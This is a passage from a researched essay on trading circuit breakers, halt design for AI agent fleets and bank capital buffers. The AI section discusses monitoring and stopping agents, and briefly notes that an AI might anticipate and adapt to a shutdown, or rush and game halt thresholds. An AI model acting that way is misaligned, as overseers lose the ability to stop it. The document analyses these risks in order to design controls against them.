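US exchanges had made a similar mistake. In 1997 they halted trading when the Dow fell by 350 points and again at 550. Share prices had risen so much that these were far smaller percentage falls than the 1988 thresholds. On 27 October a 350-point drop, only 4.54%, stopped trading at 2:36 pm. Trading resumed at 3:06, and at 3:30 the Dow reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 days since 1945, and found little evidence that buyers had run out. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%,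 20% and 30% the following year. They lowered them to the present levels after the 2010 crash, when 10% had looked too high.

### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold first triggered a trading halt when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States. The percentages below are falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
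| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On the first three days, most of the fall happened overnight, and index futures had already hit their own 5% limit before shares opened at 9:30. On 16 March the breaker tripped within two seconds of the open, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions. It could not have interrupted panic selling in stocks that were not yet trading, and in effect it postponed the opening by 15 minutes.

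The halt mechanism mostly worked. More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME had to halt its futures manually after learning of the stock halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through despite the halts. CME has since arranged for index futures to reopen five minutes before shares, which gives the share auctions a reference price.

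The MWCB Working Group, in which the exchanges were assessing their own rules, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that second-to-second price swings subsided soon after trading resumed. But share prices usually swing most in the morning, when three of the four halts happened, so some of the calm after those three would probably have come anyway.

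*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing changes in halted trading with changes in a control group. It reports higher volatility and wider spreads immediately after reopening, but also more buying, especially of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade group, found that prices steadied and selling pressure eased after halts. Investment Executive noted that the same research also found wider spreads, which make trading more expensive.

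### Rushing to sell before the doors close

Critics of halts worry most about the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before an expected halt and so bring it closer. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994), an early theoretical paper on the effect, argues that investors trade earlier when they fear they will soon be unable to, which makes prices more volatile. It also shows that when a halt will close both a main market and a smaller one, some traders move to the smaller market beforehand, which shifts volatility there.

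In a draft paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang explain why prices should also fall. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about a stock's value. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists value the stock at £100, pessimists value it at £80, and the pessimists own 10% of the wealth, the price is about £98. The optimists hold most of the stock, bought partly with borrowed money.

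Suppose the market is about to close. The optimists will not be able to sell if more bad news arrives, and those who have borrowed could be unable to repay. They therefore have to clear their debts before the closure by selling to the pessimists, who will pay only £80. Anticipating this, optimists begin to cut their borrowing while the price is still some way above the threshold. As a result, prices are lower and more volatile than they would be without the breaker, and the market is more likely to reach the threshold.

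The drop is larger when there are fewer pessimists. If they owned half the wealth, the price would start at around £90 and fall less. So a breaker could disturb a market most when nearly everyone in it is confident.

The model also helps explain why exchanges may set thresholds too tight. An exchange that uses data from years without a breaker will underestimate how often a 5% breaker would trip, because the breaker itself makes 5% falls more likely. A tight breaker makes extremely large price ranges within a day less likely, but moderately large ones more common.

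These results measure only the harm a halt does, because the model leaves out the panic, faulty orders and absent buyers that a halt might remedy. Its basic version also keeps the market shut for the rest of the day, as China's rule did after a 7% fall. A 15-minute halt should frighten investors much less.

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds evidence from E-mini trades. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the data run from 2013 to 2020 and that the researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market got closer, volatility and trading volume rose and further sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster near the threshold. This fits the model, but the distance to the threshold depends largely on how far the market has already fallen that day, and steep falls bring volatility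 and heavy trading with or without a breaker.

The MWCB Working Group saw no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. The second example is weak because the slide that left the index down 12% came in the final 35 minutes, when a 13% fall would no longer have stopped trading. The group also argued that 7% was not a special level because prices kept falling after each Level 1 halt. But the theory concerns how fast prices approach a threshold and does not require them to stop there. WFE's finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts is better evidence against a magnet effect.

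Evidence on price limits, which cap how far a price can move in a day, is just as divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier studies and finds no consensus. Researchers observed a magnet effect in Korean shares, with prices speeding up towards the limit as they neared it, while prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to turn back near the limit.

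### Comparing halted trading with what would have happened

All these disputes are hard to settle because halts occur only in extreme moments, and nobody observes how prices would have moved without them. Paused stocks are usually more volatile afterwards than other stocks, but the shock that caused the pause may also have caused the volatility. Some early researchers compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with "pseudo-halts", periods of normal trading in the same stock at a similar time of day and with a similar price change. They found more trading and volatility after real halts. However, a halt that follows a major announcement may still differ from its pseudo-halt in ways that the price change does not capture.

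In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) matched 195 trading pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with 1,755 occasions, before the pause rule existed, when the same stocks had moved more than 5% in five minutes. They chose the 195 from 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, keeping those with enough trading before and after to measure. The earlier price moves occurred between January 2009 and May 2010.

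After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as in the matched cases and stayed high for about half an hour. Spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. The pauses also had benefits. Traders used them to place orders against the price move and cancelled about 70% of those orders, compared with over 80% in normal times, which suggests that most traders were not just testing the market. The published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), keeps the overall conclusion that pauses help traders find a new price but do not calm the market.

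Volatility was also higher in the half-hour before a pause, which the researchers interpret as a magnet effect, where traders rush to trade before an expected halt. Some of their results fit that explanation poorly. Spreads were already 10% wider 45 minutes before the pause. Few traders could have seen it coming that early, because the trigger depends only on the last five minutes of prices. The paused stocks may have been under more stress than the matched ones. Until 2013, a pause required a 10% price move, while the comparison cases needed only 5%.

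Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, compare stocks that pause with stocks that don't under the same rule. This is possible because the Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its trigger in yen, not as a percentage. If the trigger is ¥30 for all stocks priced between ¥1,000 and ¥1,500, a ¥1,000 stock has to move 3% to pause, but a ¥1,450 stock only about 2%. If both receive news that would move their prices by 2.5%, only the second pauses, and the first shows roughly what the second would have done without a pause.

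Kasahara and Yamada applied this idea to the 500 largest companies on the exchange from 2014 to 2021. They had about 873,000 daily observations, nearly 9% of which included a pause at the morning opening. Using the yen thresholds to isolate the effect of a pause, they found that it reduced volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31% and narrowed spreads by 7.6 basis points (0.076 percentage points). Ninety minutes later, volatility was still lower by about 10%. A simple comparison that didn't use the thresholds made pauses look harmful, because paused stocks were more volatile.

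Order records show that while trading was on hold, investors placed orders against the price move, at prices competitive enough to partly reverse it. By the time trading began, about 14% of the initial move had reversed. On 13 March 2020, when nearly every stock in the sample paused, the orders for Toyota at 9:00 am implied a price of ¥5,850, down 7.3% from the previous close. Trading began at 9:09 at ¥5,926, down 6.1%.

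The two studies may both be right, because they measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that does not, so their result includes any change in behaviour that comes from knowing a pause is possible. Kasahara and Yamada's result leaves that change out, because traders in all the stocks they compare know the rule. Tokyo's pauses also typically follow moves of 1.5–3%, mostly at the opening, and have a median length of three minutes, while Nasdaq's follow larger moves during the day. The Tokyo study is more convincing on whether an existing pause does any good, since its comparison does not depend on two periods being alike, but it does not show whether an exchange without a pause rule should adopt one.

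European evidence is mixed. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 instruments on EU trading venues between April and December 2016. Volatility was lower after a halt but spreads were wider, and the halts did not impair price discovery.

### Gaps in liquidity and real bad news

Halts have worked best when prices fell because buyers were briefly missing. The price should then recover once buyers arrive, as it did after the five-second pause in 2010. Tokyo's pauses helped most with less frequently traded stocks, where a few extra orders make the most difference. An older study of the New York Stock Exchange, which Hautsch and Horvath cite, likewise found that prices tended to reverse after halts caused by an imbalance of orders, but tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts caused by news.

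When bad news is true, the price has to fall, and a halt can only change when and how smoothly it falls. In Tokyo, halts helped less after overnight price drops, when the whole market had moved sharply, and for stocks that were already volatile. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that investors are reluctant to buy when they think prices will fall further. Halts therefore help least in a system-wide crisis.

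Winkelmann (2025) also found that when an announcement trips the breaker in E-mini futures, traders treat the halt as information on top of the announcement. Prices then tend to overshoot the level that the announcement alone would justify. Vereckey reports that, according to Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the magnet-effect model, the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the thresholds in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts.

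Even so, halting one stock may protect others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a suspension might not improve trading in the suspended stock, but in falling markets it helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks. Preventing that spread matters more to a macroprudential authority than improving trading in the suspended stock. The funds of August 2015 suggest that halts can also spread trouble if they remove prices that other traders rely on.

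Trading halts have worked better when they are short, leave the order book open and end in an auction. In Tokyo, a pause ends as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, and until then the permitted price range widens every three minutes. In March 2020, exchange-traded products whose reopening auctions could be extended in a similar way were less likely to pause again soon afterwards. Price limits, which let trading continue but forbid any price beyond the limit, seem to work less well. *Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Yang, 2003) found in Spanish data that volatility stayed level after halts but rose after stocks hit a price limit.

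Trading halts have worked worst when the thresholds were tight and close together and the second one closed the market for a long time. A threshold has to be wide compared with the market's ordinary swings, which is why Chen recommends a wider one for China than for the United States. Halts and restarts also need to be coordinated across markets that trade the same risk, or traders will move to whichever market is open.

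Chen would go further and have regulators look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a related model, in which a trigger based on volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one based on price. Such a trigger might better distinguish a lack of buyers from bad news. But it would be harder for investors to predict and for exchanges to explain than a 7% fall in price, which is a crude signal but one that everyone can check.

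## Designing a halt for AI agents

A stock exchange can base a halt on price because all traders watch the same price. Most AI agents work in settings with no such shared measure. A fleet of agents that books travel, answers customers or maintains hospital computers has no index whose 7% fall could trigger a halt, so the designers of a halt must first choose something else to measure.

### Choosing a signal

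Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a circuit breaker in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) for a future economy in which large numbers of agents hire and pay one another. This economy would run inside a controlled environment, with monitored gates between it and the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. The circuit breaker would monitor volatility, as exchanges do, along with signals particular to agents, including a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The proposal does not set thresholds for these signals.

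Every candidate signal has a blind spot.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses or mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Selling that feeds on itself | Harm outside markets |
| Transactions between agents | Loops in which agents keep setting one another off | Cannot tell a fault from a good reason to hurry, such as a storm that closes an airport |
| Error rates | Faulty updates, overloaded services | Agents that succeed in doing the wrong thing |
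| Share of agents taking the same action | Shared mistakes, runs | Cannot tell a shared mistake from a correct response to real news |

Error rates are the easiest signal to collect because most software already records them, but they are a poor measure of correlated behaviour. If thousands of savings agents act on the same false report and empty their customers' accounts, every transfer goes through and the error rate is zero.

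The threshold also has to allow for the correlation between agents on an ordinary day. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 trading agents, ten sell in an average minute. If they acted independently, a threshold of 30 sellers would almost never trip by accident, because it is more than six standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is less than one standard deviation above, and the halt would keep tripping when nothing was wrong.

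### Why seconds matter

Suppose a fault starts in one agent and doubles in size every 10 seconds. It will be 64 times its original size if a halt takes effect after 60 seconds, compared with 1.4 times if the halt takes effect after 5 seconds. In March 2020, CME needed about a minute to halt its futures by hand. If the fault kept doubling, it would spread to all of a fleet of 10,000 agents in a little over two minutes.

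The delay includes the time to notice the fault, to decide, and to make the stop take effect. An automatic rule removes most of the time spent deciding, but it may stop the fleet for nothing. Designers can reduce that risk by waiting for more evidence, and the wait costs less than one might expect. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, the average delay before detection is

Δ [½ + ln(1/*α*)/*D*],

where Δ is the time between checks, *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms, and *D* measures how clearly one check distinguishes a fault from normal behaviour. With a check every second, *D* = 1 and *α* = 0.001, detection takes about 7.4 seconds. Making *α* ten times smaller adds 2.3 seconds, in which the fault above grows by about 17%. If *D* is small because the fault looks much like normal work, the same extra caution costs far more.

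A fleet's monitors can have the same monoculture problem as its agents, so adding similar monitors helps less than it seems to. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitors with a common blind spot cannot compensate for one another's failures, however many there are. If all the monitors read the same activity log, corrupting that log misleads every one of them.

### What to stop

Stopping one agent causes little disruption and works well if only that agent has gone wrong, but it does little against a bad model update, because thousands of other agents have the same fault.

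Stopping every agent on one model fits that case better. But it also stops agents doing unrelated work, so a fault that shows up in trading could shut down a hospital's appointment system. A model's provider can do this only where it runs the model itself. If the weights are public, many operators run their own copies, and each would have to stop its own.

A halt on a platform, such as a marketplace or a payment network, stops agents regardless of which model they run on. But it also stops people, unless the platform can identify which users are agents. Stopping all activity is the surest way to end a cascade, but it is also the most likely to cause serious harm itself.

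Designers can also leave the agents running and cut the links between them. Nagaraj and Lee show that if faults spread evenly across the fleet, splitting it into isolated groups divides the average number of further faults each fault causes by the number of groups. If each fault causes 1.5 more on average, splitting the fleet into two isolated halves lowers that to 0.75, and the cascade dies out. Agents can keep working within their own half. The split does not protect against a common shock, which reaches both halves directly.

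### Slowing down before stopping

Tomašev and colleagues would start with mild measures. When the breaker trips, it could automatically raise the cost of transactions or limit how many requests an agent can send. It would apply these measures only to agents that are acting very fast or to the affected part of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. If the agents' collective abilities jump suddenly, the proposal includes other emergency steps, such as quarantining agents or switching off tools that let them modify themselves.

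Fees are better suited to curbing spam than to stopping a run. A fee deters an agent that sends thousands of speculative offers, each worth almost nothing. It has little effect on an agent moving £50,000 out of a bank that appears to be failing, because even a £5 charge is trivial next to the possible loss. A rate limit restrains both agents.

Slowing the agents can give people time to decide whether to stop them. Suppose a rate limit cuts the fleet to a quarter of its normal speed 5 seconds after the fault above begins, so that the fault then doubles every 40 seconds. If a person orders a full stop at 60 seconds, the fault will have grown to 3.7 times its original size, compared with 64 times without the rate limit.

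However, slowing a cascade only delays it unless someone uses the time to repair agents before they pass the fault on. Without repairs, if each faulty agent causes 1.5 further failures at full speed, it will still cause 1.5 at a quarter of the speed.

The threshold for slowing agents can be low and the threshold for stopping them much higher, because a false alarm does much less harm if it only slows them. China's experience with stock-market circuit breakers in 2016 is a reason to keep the two thresholds far apart.

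### How long to wait

US market-wide halts at the first two levels last 15 minutes, regardless of what traders learn in that time. Under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, a halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the problem, and full operation would resume once the analysts had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

If a halt has a fixed length, everyone knows when work will restart, but it may restart before anyone has repaired the fault. An open-ended halt avoids that, but the people who depend on the agents can't plan around it, and analysts may be slow to declare a strange event safe. One compromise is a short, fixed halt that someone can renew if they give reasons each time.

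Long halts also leave a backlog. Suppose agents send a platform 100 tasks a second, the platform can handle 125, and the tasks keep arriving while it is halted. After a 10-minute halt, 60,000 tasks are waiting. The platform can clear only 25 of them a second while keeping up with new tasks, so catching up takes another 40 minutes. If it could handle 200 tasks a second, catching up would take 10 minutes.

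Before ending a halt, operators need to know whether the fault is still there. This can be hard to tell while agents are paused, because the halt stops their actions whether or not the fault remains. Nagaraj and Lee propose monitoring what agents attempt, such as the orders they draft, before any control blocks it. If savings agents are still drafting transfers during the pause, the false report is still misleading them.

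### Restarting without a second wave

Suppose 10,000 paused agents each send one request when they resume. If they all resume within one second, a service that can handle 500 requests a second would fail. If they instead resume at random times over 100 seconds, the service would receive about 100 requests a second, and rarely more than 130, which is well within its capacity.

Software engineers have dealt with this problem for years, and one of their standard remedies is also called a circuit breaker. Michael Nygard popularised it in his 2007 book *Release It!* A program that relies on another service counts how many of its requests fail. When too many do, the breaker "opens" and the program stops sending requests for a while, perhaps using a stored answer in the meantime. It then sends a few trial requests and returns to normal if they succeed.

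Engineers also space retries at random. If 9,500 requests fail together and every program tries again 10 seconds later, the service receives all 9,500 at once again. So each program waits for a random time, and the maximum wait doubles after each failure, perhaps from 10 seconds to 20 and then 40. The random times should come from an ordinary random-number generator. Language models asked to pick a random number tend to favour a few, so agents that chose their own waiting times might well retry at the same time.

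The software breaker can act within seconds because each program trips its own breaker without a central authority. It's a good model for restarting a fleet, but a weaker one for deciding when to stop it. It trips on failed requests, so it would not react to the savings agents, whose transfers all succeed. It is designed to protect programs from a failing service, while a macroprudential halt has to protect everyone else from the agents' actions. If every program switches to the same backup when its breaker opens, the backup may fail too.

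Spacing out the restart prevents congestion but doesn't remove the original cause. If 6,000 agents still rely on the false report, they will empty their accounts over 100 seconds instead of one. Operators therefore need to correct the information first and then restart a few agents as a test. A small test is enough when behaviour is correlated. If 60% of the fleet would still act on the report, a trial with 20 agents is practically certain to reveal it.

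A small trial is much worse at revealing feedback. Suppose each faulty agent causes an average of 1.5 further failures when the whole fleet is running. Inactive agents can't catch the fault, so with half the fleet active the average falls to 0.75 and any fault soon dies out. The average exceeds 1 when more than two-thirds of the agents are active. Trials with 10% and then 50% of the fleet would both go well, but the full restart could set off another cascade. Operators should restart in stages and measure this average at each stage, so that they can see it approaching 1.

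### Half-finished work and services that depend on agents

Investors own the same shares after a trading halt as before it, and their unexecuted orders are still waiting unless someone has cancelled them. But stopping an AI agent mid-task may leave things worse than if it had never started. For example, an agent stopped while moving patient records to a new system could leave half of them in each system, so a doctor who checks either one finds an incomplete history.

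One remedy is to divide work into steps that are either completed or undone, and to let agents stop only between steps. This makes the halt slower. If a step takes up to 20 seconds, a fault that doubles every 10 seconds can become four times as large before the last agent stops. A designer might accept that delay for agents that move records but require an immediate stop for agents that send payments.

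Agents also delegate. If one agent has asked a second to do part of a job, and the second has asked a third, stopping the first may leave the others running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems that reliably track all delegated work. They also call for safe ways to resume if the analysis finds the interruption was unnecessary.

The economist Jón Danielsson doubts that authorities could simply turn AI systems off. In *AI and financial stability*, slides for a banking supervision conference, Danielsson (2025) contrasts trading halts with shutting down AI that other systems depend on. Shutting it down might cause more disruption than leaving it on, especially when AI systems at several institutions interact. Danielsson adds that an AI system might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. This is a reason to put the halt outside the agent, for example in the payment network that carries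 out its instructions, so that stopping the agent does not require its cooperation.

The most serious difference between halting trading and halting AI agents is probably how much people depend on what is halted. Investors can usually do without trading for 15 minutes, but a hospital whose agents run its computers may not be able to do without them for that long. Exempting essential services, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for a full pause, only partly solves this, because faults in those services are also among the most harmful. Such services need a fallback, such as trained staff, a simpler program or the previous version of the model. After a faulty update, returning to the previous version may make a longer halt unnecessary.

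### When there is no exchange to close

US exchanges can halt trading at the same time because they share one rule and one index, but agents may be spread over many platforms that share neither. The economist Tobias Adrian raised a similar concern about finance at the Sintra forum. AI could bring the speed and automation of the most heavily traded markets to less-traded assets, including those that dealers buy and sell privately. Adrian (2026) warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. If one venue halted, fast agents could move to another that stayed open, as traders could.

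Bank deposits are a difficult case. Michael Barr warned about deposit runs in a speech on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents could instantly detect better interest rates or signs of a bank's weakness and move money on their own. The result might be "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to step in. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Barr saw this risk even in legitimate agents acting for retail customers.

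No single venue handles all these withdrawals, so the nearest thing to a trading halt would be to stop payments at one bank or at all of them. In March 1933 the US government closed every bank for about a week and then let sound ones reopen in stages. The closure helped to end a run, but in the meantime people and businesses had no normal access to their money. Closing one bank is less drastic, but it could frighten customers of similar banks, whose agents would see the closure within seconds.

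Halting only agents' transfers would do less damage, but the bank would have to know which transfers come from agents. Barr said that major banks were already finding agents that tried to act in customers' accounts and that the banks could not verify as genuine or as having the customer's consent. He called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. A targeted halt would need at least strict authentication. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and require every agent in their market to have an unforgeable identity linked to a legally identified owner.

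A deposit halt would also need a signal to trigger it. Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, said in American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows* that supervisors need real-time information about deposits and past figures to compare it with. Without the past figures, a supervisor who sees £200 million leave a bank in ten minutes cannot tell whether it is a run or ordinary payroll payments.

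A standing delay may suit deposits better than a halt. Suppose banks always held large transfers by agents for 30 minutes. Customers would have no reason to take the delay as a sign that a bank was in trouble, because it would apply on good days too, whereas a halt used only in a crisis would alert everyone to the crisis. The bank would also have half an hour to correct a false report and let customers cancel their transfers. But honest customers would have to put up with slower payments every day, and if the bank were failing, the delay would only postpone the run.

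It is unclear how soon banks will need such a rule. The experts in Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) thought a mass withdrawal by agents was unlikely any time soon because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Both obstacles could shrink as agents improve. For example, an agent that automatically manages savings can move money without waiting for its owner to act.

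### Harm that happens in one step

Some harm leaves no time for a halt. When an agent sends a wire transfer that nobody can recall, there may be no moment between "not yet" and "too late". Nagaraj and Lee treat such an event as arriving at random with a hazard rate *h*, its average frequency per unit of time. The chance of at least one event within a time *T* is then

1 − *e*^(−*hT*),

however good the monitoring is and however quickly the controller can intervene.

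If a fleet makes one irreversible error every 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Faster halts and extra monitors don't change that. If the operator removes the dangerous permission from most agents, so that the average becomes one error every 10,000 days, the chance falls to about 3.6%. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms already work this way, checking orders against hard limits before they reach the exchange instead of relying on monitors to catch an oversized trade afterwards.

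The result assumes that the event takes no time at all and that nothing the controller does while the system is running can change the hazard rate. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these strong assumptions, so its relevance depends on how many harms fit them. An agent that drafts a strange command a minute before running it gives a warning, and pausing the agent in that minute would prevent the harm. A bank that holds a transfer for 30 minutes creates time to halt what would otherwise be a one-step event.

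The formula also gives only the chance of at least one event, not how many follow. If a faulty fleet sends 1,000 wrong payments one after another, a halt after the tenth can't recover the first ten, but it prevents the other 990. A halt can therefore greatly reduce losses that add up, but it comes too late if the first event is itself the catastrophe.

Many harms build up gradually, and Nagaraj and Lee's model allows for these too. A halt can contain them if detection and reaction together take less time than the harm takes to become dangerous. For example, if an agent's unauthorised spending grows by £200 a second and becomes serious at £10,000, the operator has 50 seconds, which is enough for an automatic halt that takes 12 seconds but not for a person who takes two minutes. So a halt is a reasonable main defence against gradual harm, but irreversible actions need limits or delays set before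 the agent starts work.

### Would agents rush the threshold?

Traders may hurry to sell before an expected halt, and agents could do the same much faster. Danielsson expects private firms' responses to synchronise around shared signals and thresholds as AI shortens decision times. In a crisis, institutions gain by working out what the majority will do and doing it first.

Agents have more reason to act before a halt begins when they could lose more by waiting. An agent booking a hotel loses little in a five-minute pause, but one withdrawing uninsured savings could lose most of them by arriving late. The agents' instructions probably matter as well. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, agents began to follow the crowd only after they received guidance on maximising profit. That experiment had no halt, but it suggests that agents tuned for profit would be the most likely to try to get ahead of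 one.

Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of monitoring from the agents so that they cannot game it. Danielsson, however, favours transparent triggers for emergency support from a central bank. If trading systems know that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, they have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. The two recommendations are compatible because agents that expect a halt have a reason to act before it starts, whereas a promise of support removes a reason to sell. Danielsson adds that a badly designed trigger for support would also encourage gaming.

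Secrecy also has drawbacks. Operators cannot prepare their agents to stop safely if they don't know what kind of stop to expect, and outsiders cannot check whether the authority applied its rule fairly. The threshold may not stay secret either, since each halt reveals something about it. If many agents run on one model, they may all make the same guess about the threshold and rush at the same moment to act before it is reached. The authority could reasonably publish how a halt works and how it ends while keeping the exact trigger private.

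A halt may work better if it removes the reward for rushing. If a halt at 10:00 also holds every transfer requested since 9:55, an agent that hurried at 9:58 gains nothing. To escape, it would have had to act before 9:55, when the signs of trouble were weaker. This works only if transfers take at least five minutes to become final, so it would suit a bank that already delays agents' payments but not one that sends them instantly.

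## Building a reserve in calm times and releasing it in stress

Halting AI agents can stop further harm, but it does not help the people they have already harmed, and someone has to do the agents' work in the meantime. Operators need a reserve to deal with both problems. Reforms after the 2008 crisis gave banks such a reserve, the countercyclical capital buffer, and its record offers some guidance on what operators of AI agents could usefully set aside.

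### From a credit boom to a capital requirement

National authorities set the buffer with the help of a formula in the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees international banking standards.

The authority works out how much households and businesses owe as a percentage of GDP and subtracts the long-term trend in that ratio. If they owe 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the credit-to-GDP gap is 6 percentage points. A large gap may be a sign that debt is growing faster than the economy can support.

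The formula converts the gap into a suggested buffer. A gap of 2 points or less calls for no extra capital, and a gap of 10 points or more calls for 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. For a gap of *g* points in between, the suggestion rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (*g* − 2)/8.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with £100 billion of these assets would need £1.25 billion of extra capital. Safe loans count towards risk-weighted assets at only part of their value. For example, a £200,000 mortgage with a weight of 20% counts as £40,000.

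This is only a starting point. In its current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the Basel Committee expects authorities to use their own judgement and explain it. Authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice before raising the buffer. Each bank's buffer is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. A bank with 60% of its lending in a country with a 2% rate and 40% in a country with a 0.5% rate needs a buffer of 1.4%.

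In a crisis, the authority can cut the rate to zero immediately. The £1.25 billion is then free to absorb losses or support new loans. A bank may also use its buffer without a release, but it then faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. The Basel Committee recommends that authorities say how long they expect a release to last, so that banks don't avoid using the buffer for fear of having to rebuild it straight away.

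The formula is a poor guide to when to release the buffer. If debt is 150% of GDP and a recession shrinks the economy by 4%, the same debt becomes about 156% of GDP. The gap widens by about 6 points, so the formula calls for more capital just as banks need relief. The Basel Committee warns against following the gap in such cases and adds that the statistical trend captures turning points badly. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the critics' points but defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises.

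### Britain's standing 2%

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee keeps the British buffer at 2%, its "neutral" rate for times when risks are neither high nor low. Under the Basel formula, a 2% buffer corresponds to a credit-to-GDP gap of 8.4 percentage points. Britain's gap has been negative for more than a decade, so the formula alone would give a buffer of zero.

The committee prefers a standing reserve because some shocks, such as COVID-19, are not preceded by a boom. In July 2026 the Bank of England said that a buffer rate of around 2% helps banks absorb unexpected shocks without cutting lending in a way that makes matters worse. The Basel Committee now accepts such neutral buffers but does not require them.

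On 26 November 2026 the committee completed a wider review of bank capital and left the neutral rate at 2%. According to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the review's proposals would lower major banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, by about 0.5 percentage points in normal times. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that would mean a reduction of about £500 million.

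The proposed cut in bank capital requirements would come from the fixed minimum for domestic lending, not the buffer, so the authority could release a larger share of what remained. The change is meant to reduce the overlap between several requirements, including the buffer, that currently depend on how much a bank lends at home. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, will consult on it. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the change would bring requirements into line with a benchmark of around 13%, which the committee lowered from 14% in December 2025. The committee warned that cutting much further would risk instability.

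In its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, a letter of 28 October 2026, HM Treasury asked the committee to deliver its capital reforms as quickly as possible and said it expected more proposals. An operator that kept staff on standby for years without an incident would probably face similar pressure from its finance department.

### Absorbing losses

The best-known evidence that such reserves work comes from Spain. From 2000, Spanish banks had to set money aside in good years against loans that had not yet gone bad, and could draw on it when losses rose. These "dynamic provisions" came out of profits and were not a capital requirement, but served the same purpose. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina studied them in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017).

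The rule affected some banks more than others because they made different kinds of loans. Many firms also borrowed from more than one bank, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm and separate a bank's willingness to lend from the firm's wish to borrow. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points, firms' employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

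Those effects are large, but they are differences between banks, not the outcome for Spain as a whole. The reserves were far too small to cover the losses that followed the property crash, and in 2012 the government had to borrow about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue banks.

In March 2020, the committee cut Britain's buffer from 1% to zero. Banks with more of their lending in Britain got more relief. The Bank of England cites a 2023 study by Aakriti Mathur and others, which found that the banks whose requirements fell most tightened their lending conditions less and were less likely to take other defensive steps. Governments were also guaranteeing business loans at the time, and banks' losses were modest, so the episode is better evidence of banks' confidence than of their ability to survive heavy losses.

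American banks had no such release, because the US countercyclical buffer was already zero. They were free to use their other capital buffers, but banks that entered the pandemic close to those buffers protected them by cutting lending. *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (2021), by Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay, reports that these banks reduced loan commitments to small and mid-sized firms by 1.4% more per quarter than banks with plenty of room, and were 4% more likely to end an existing lending relationship.

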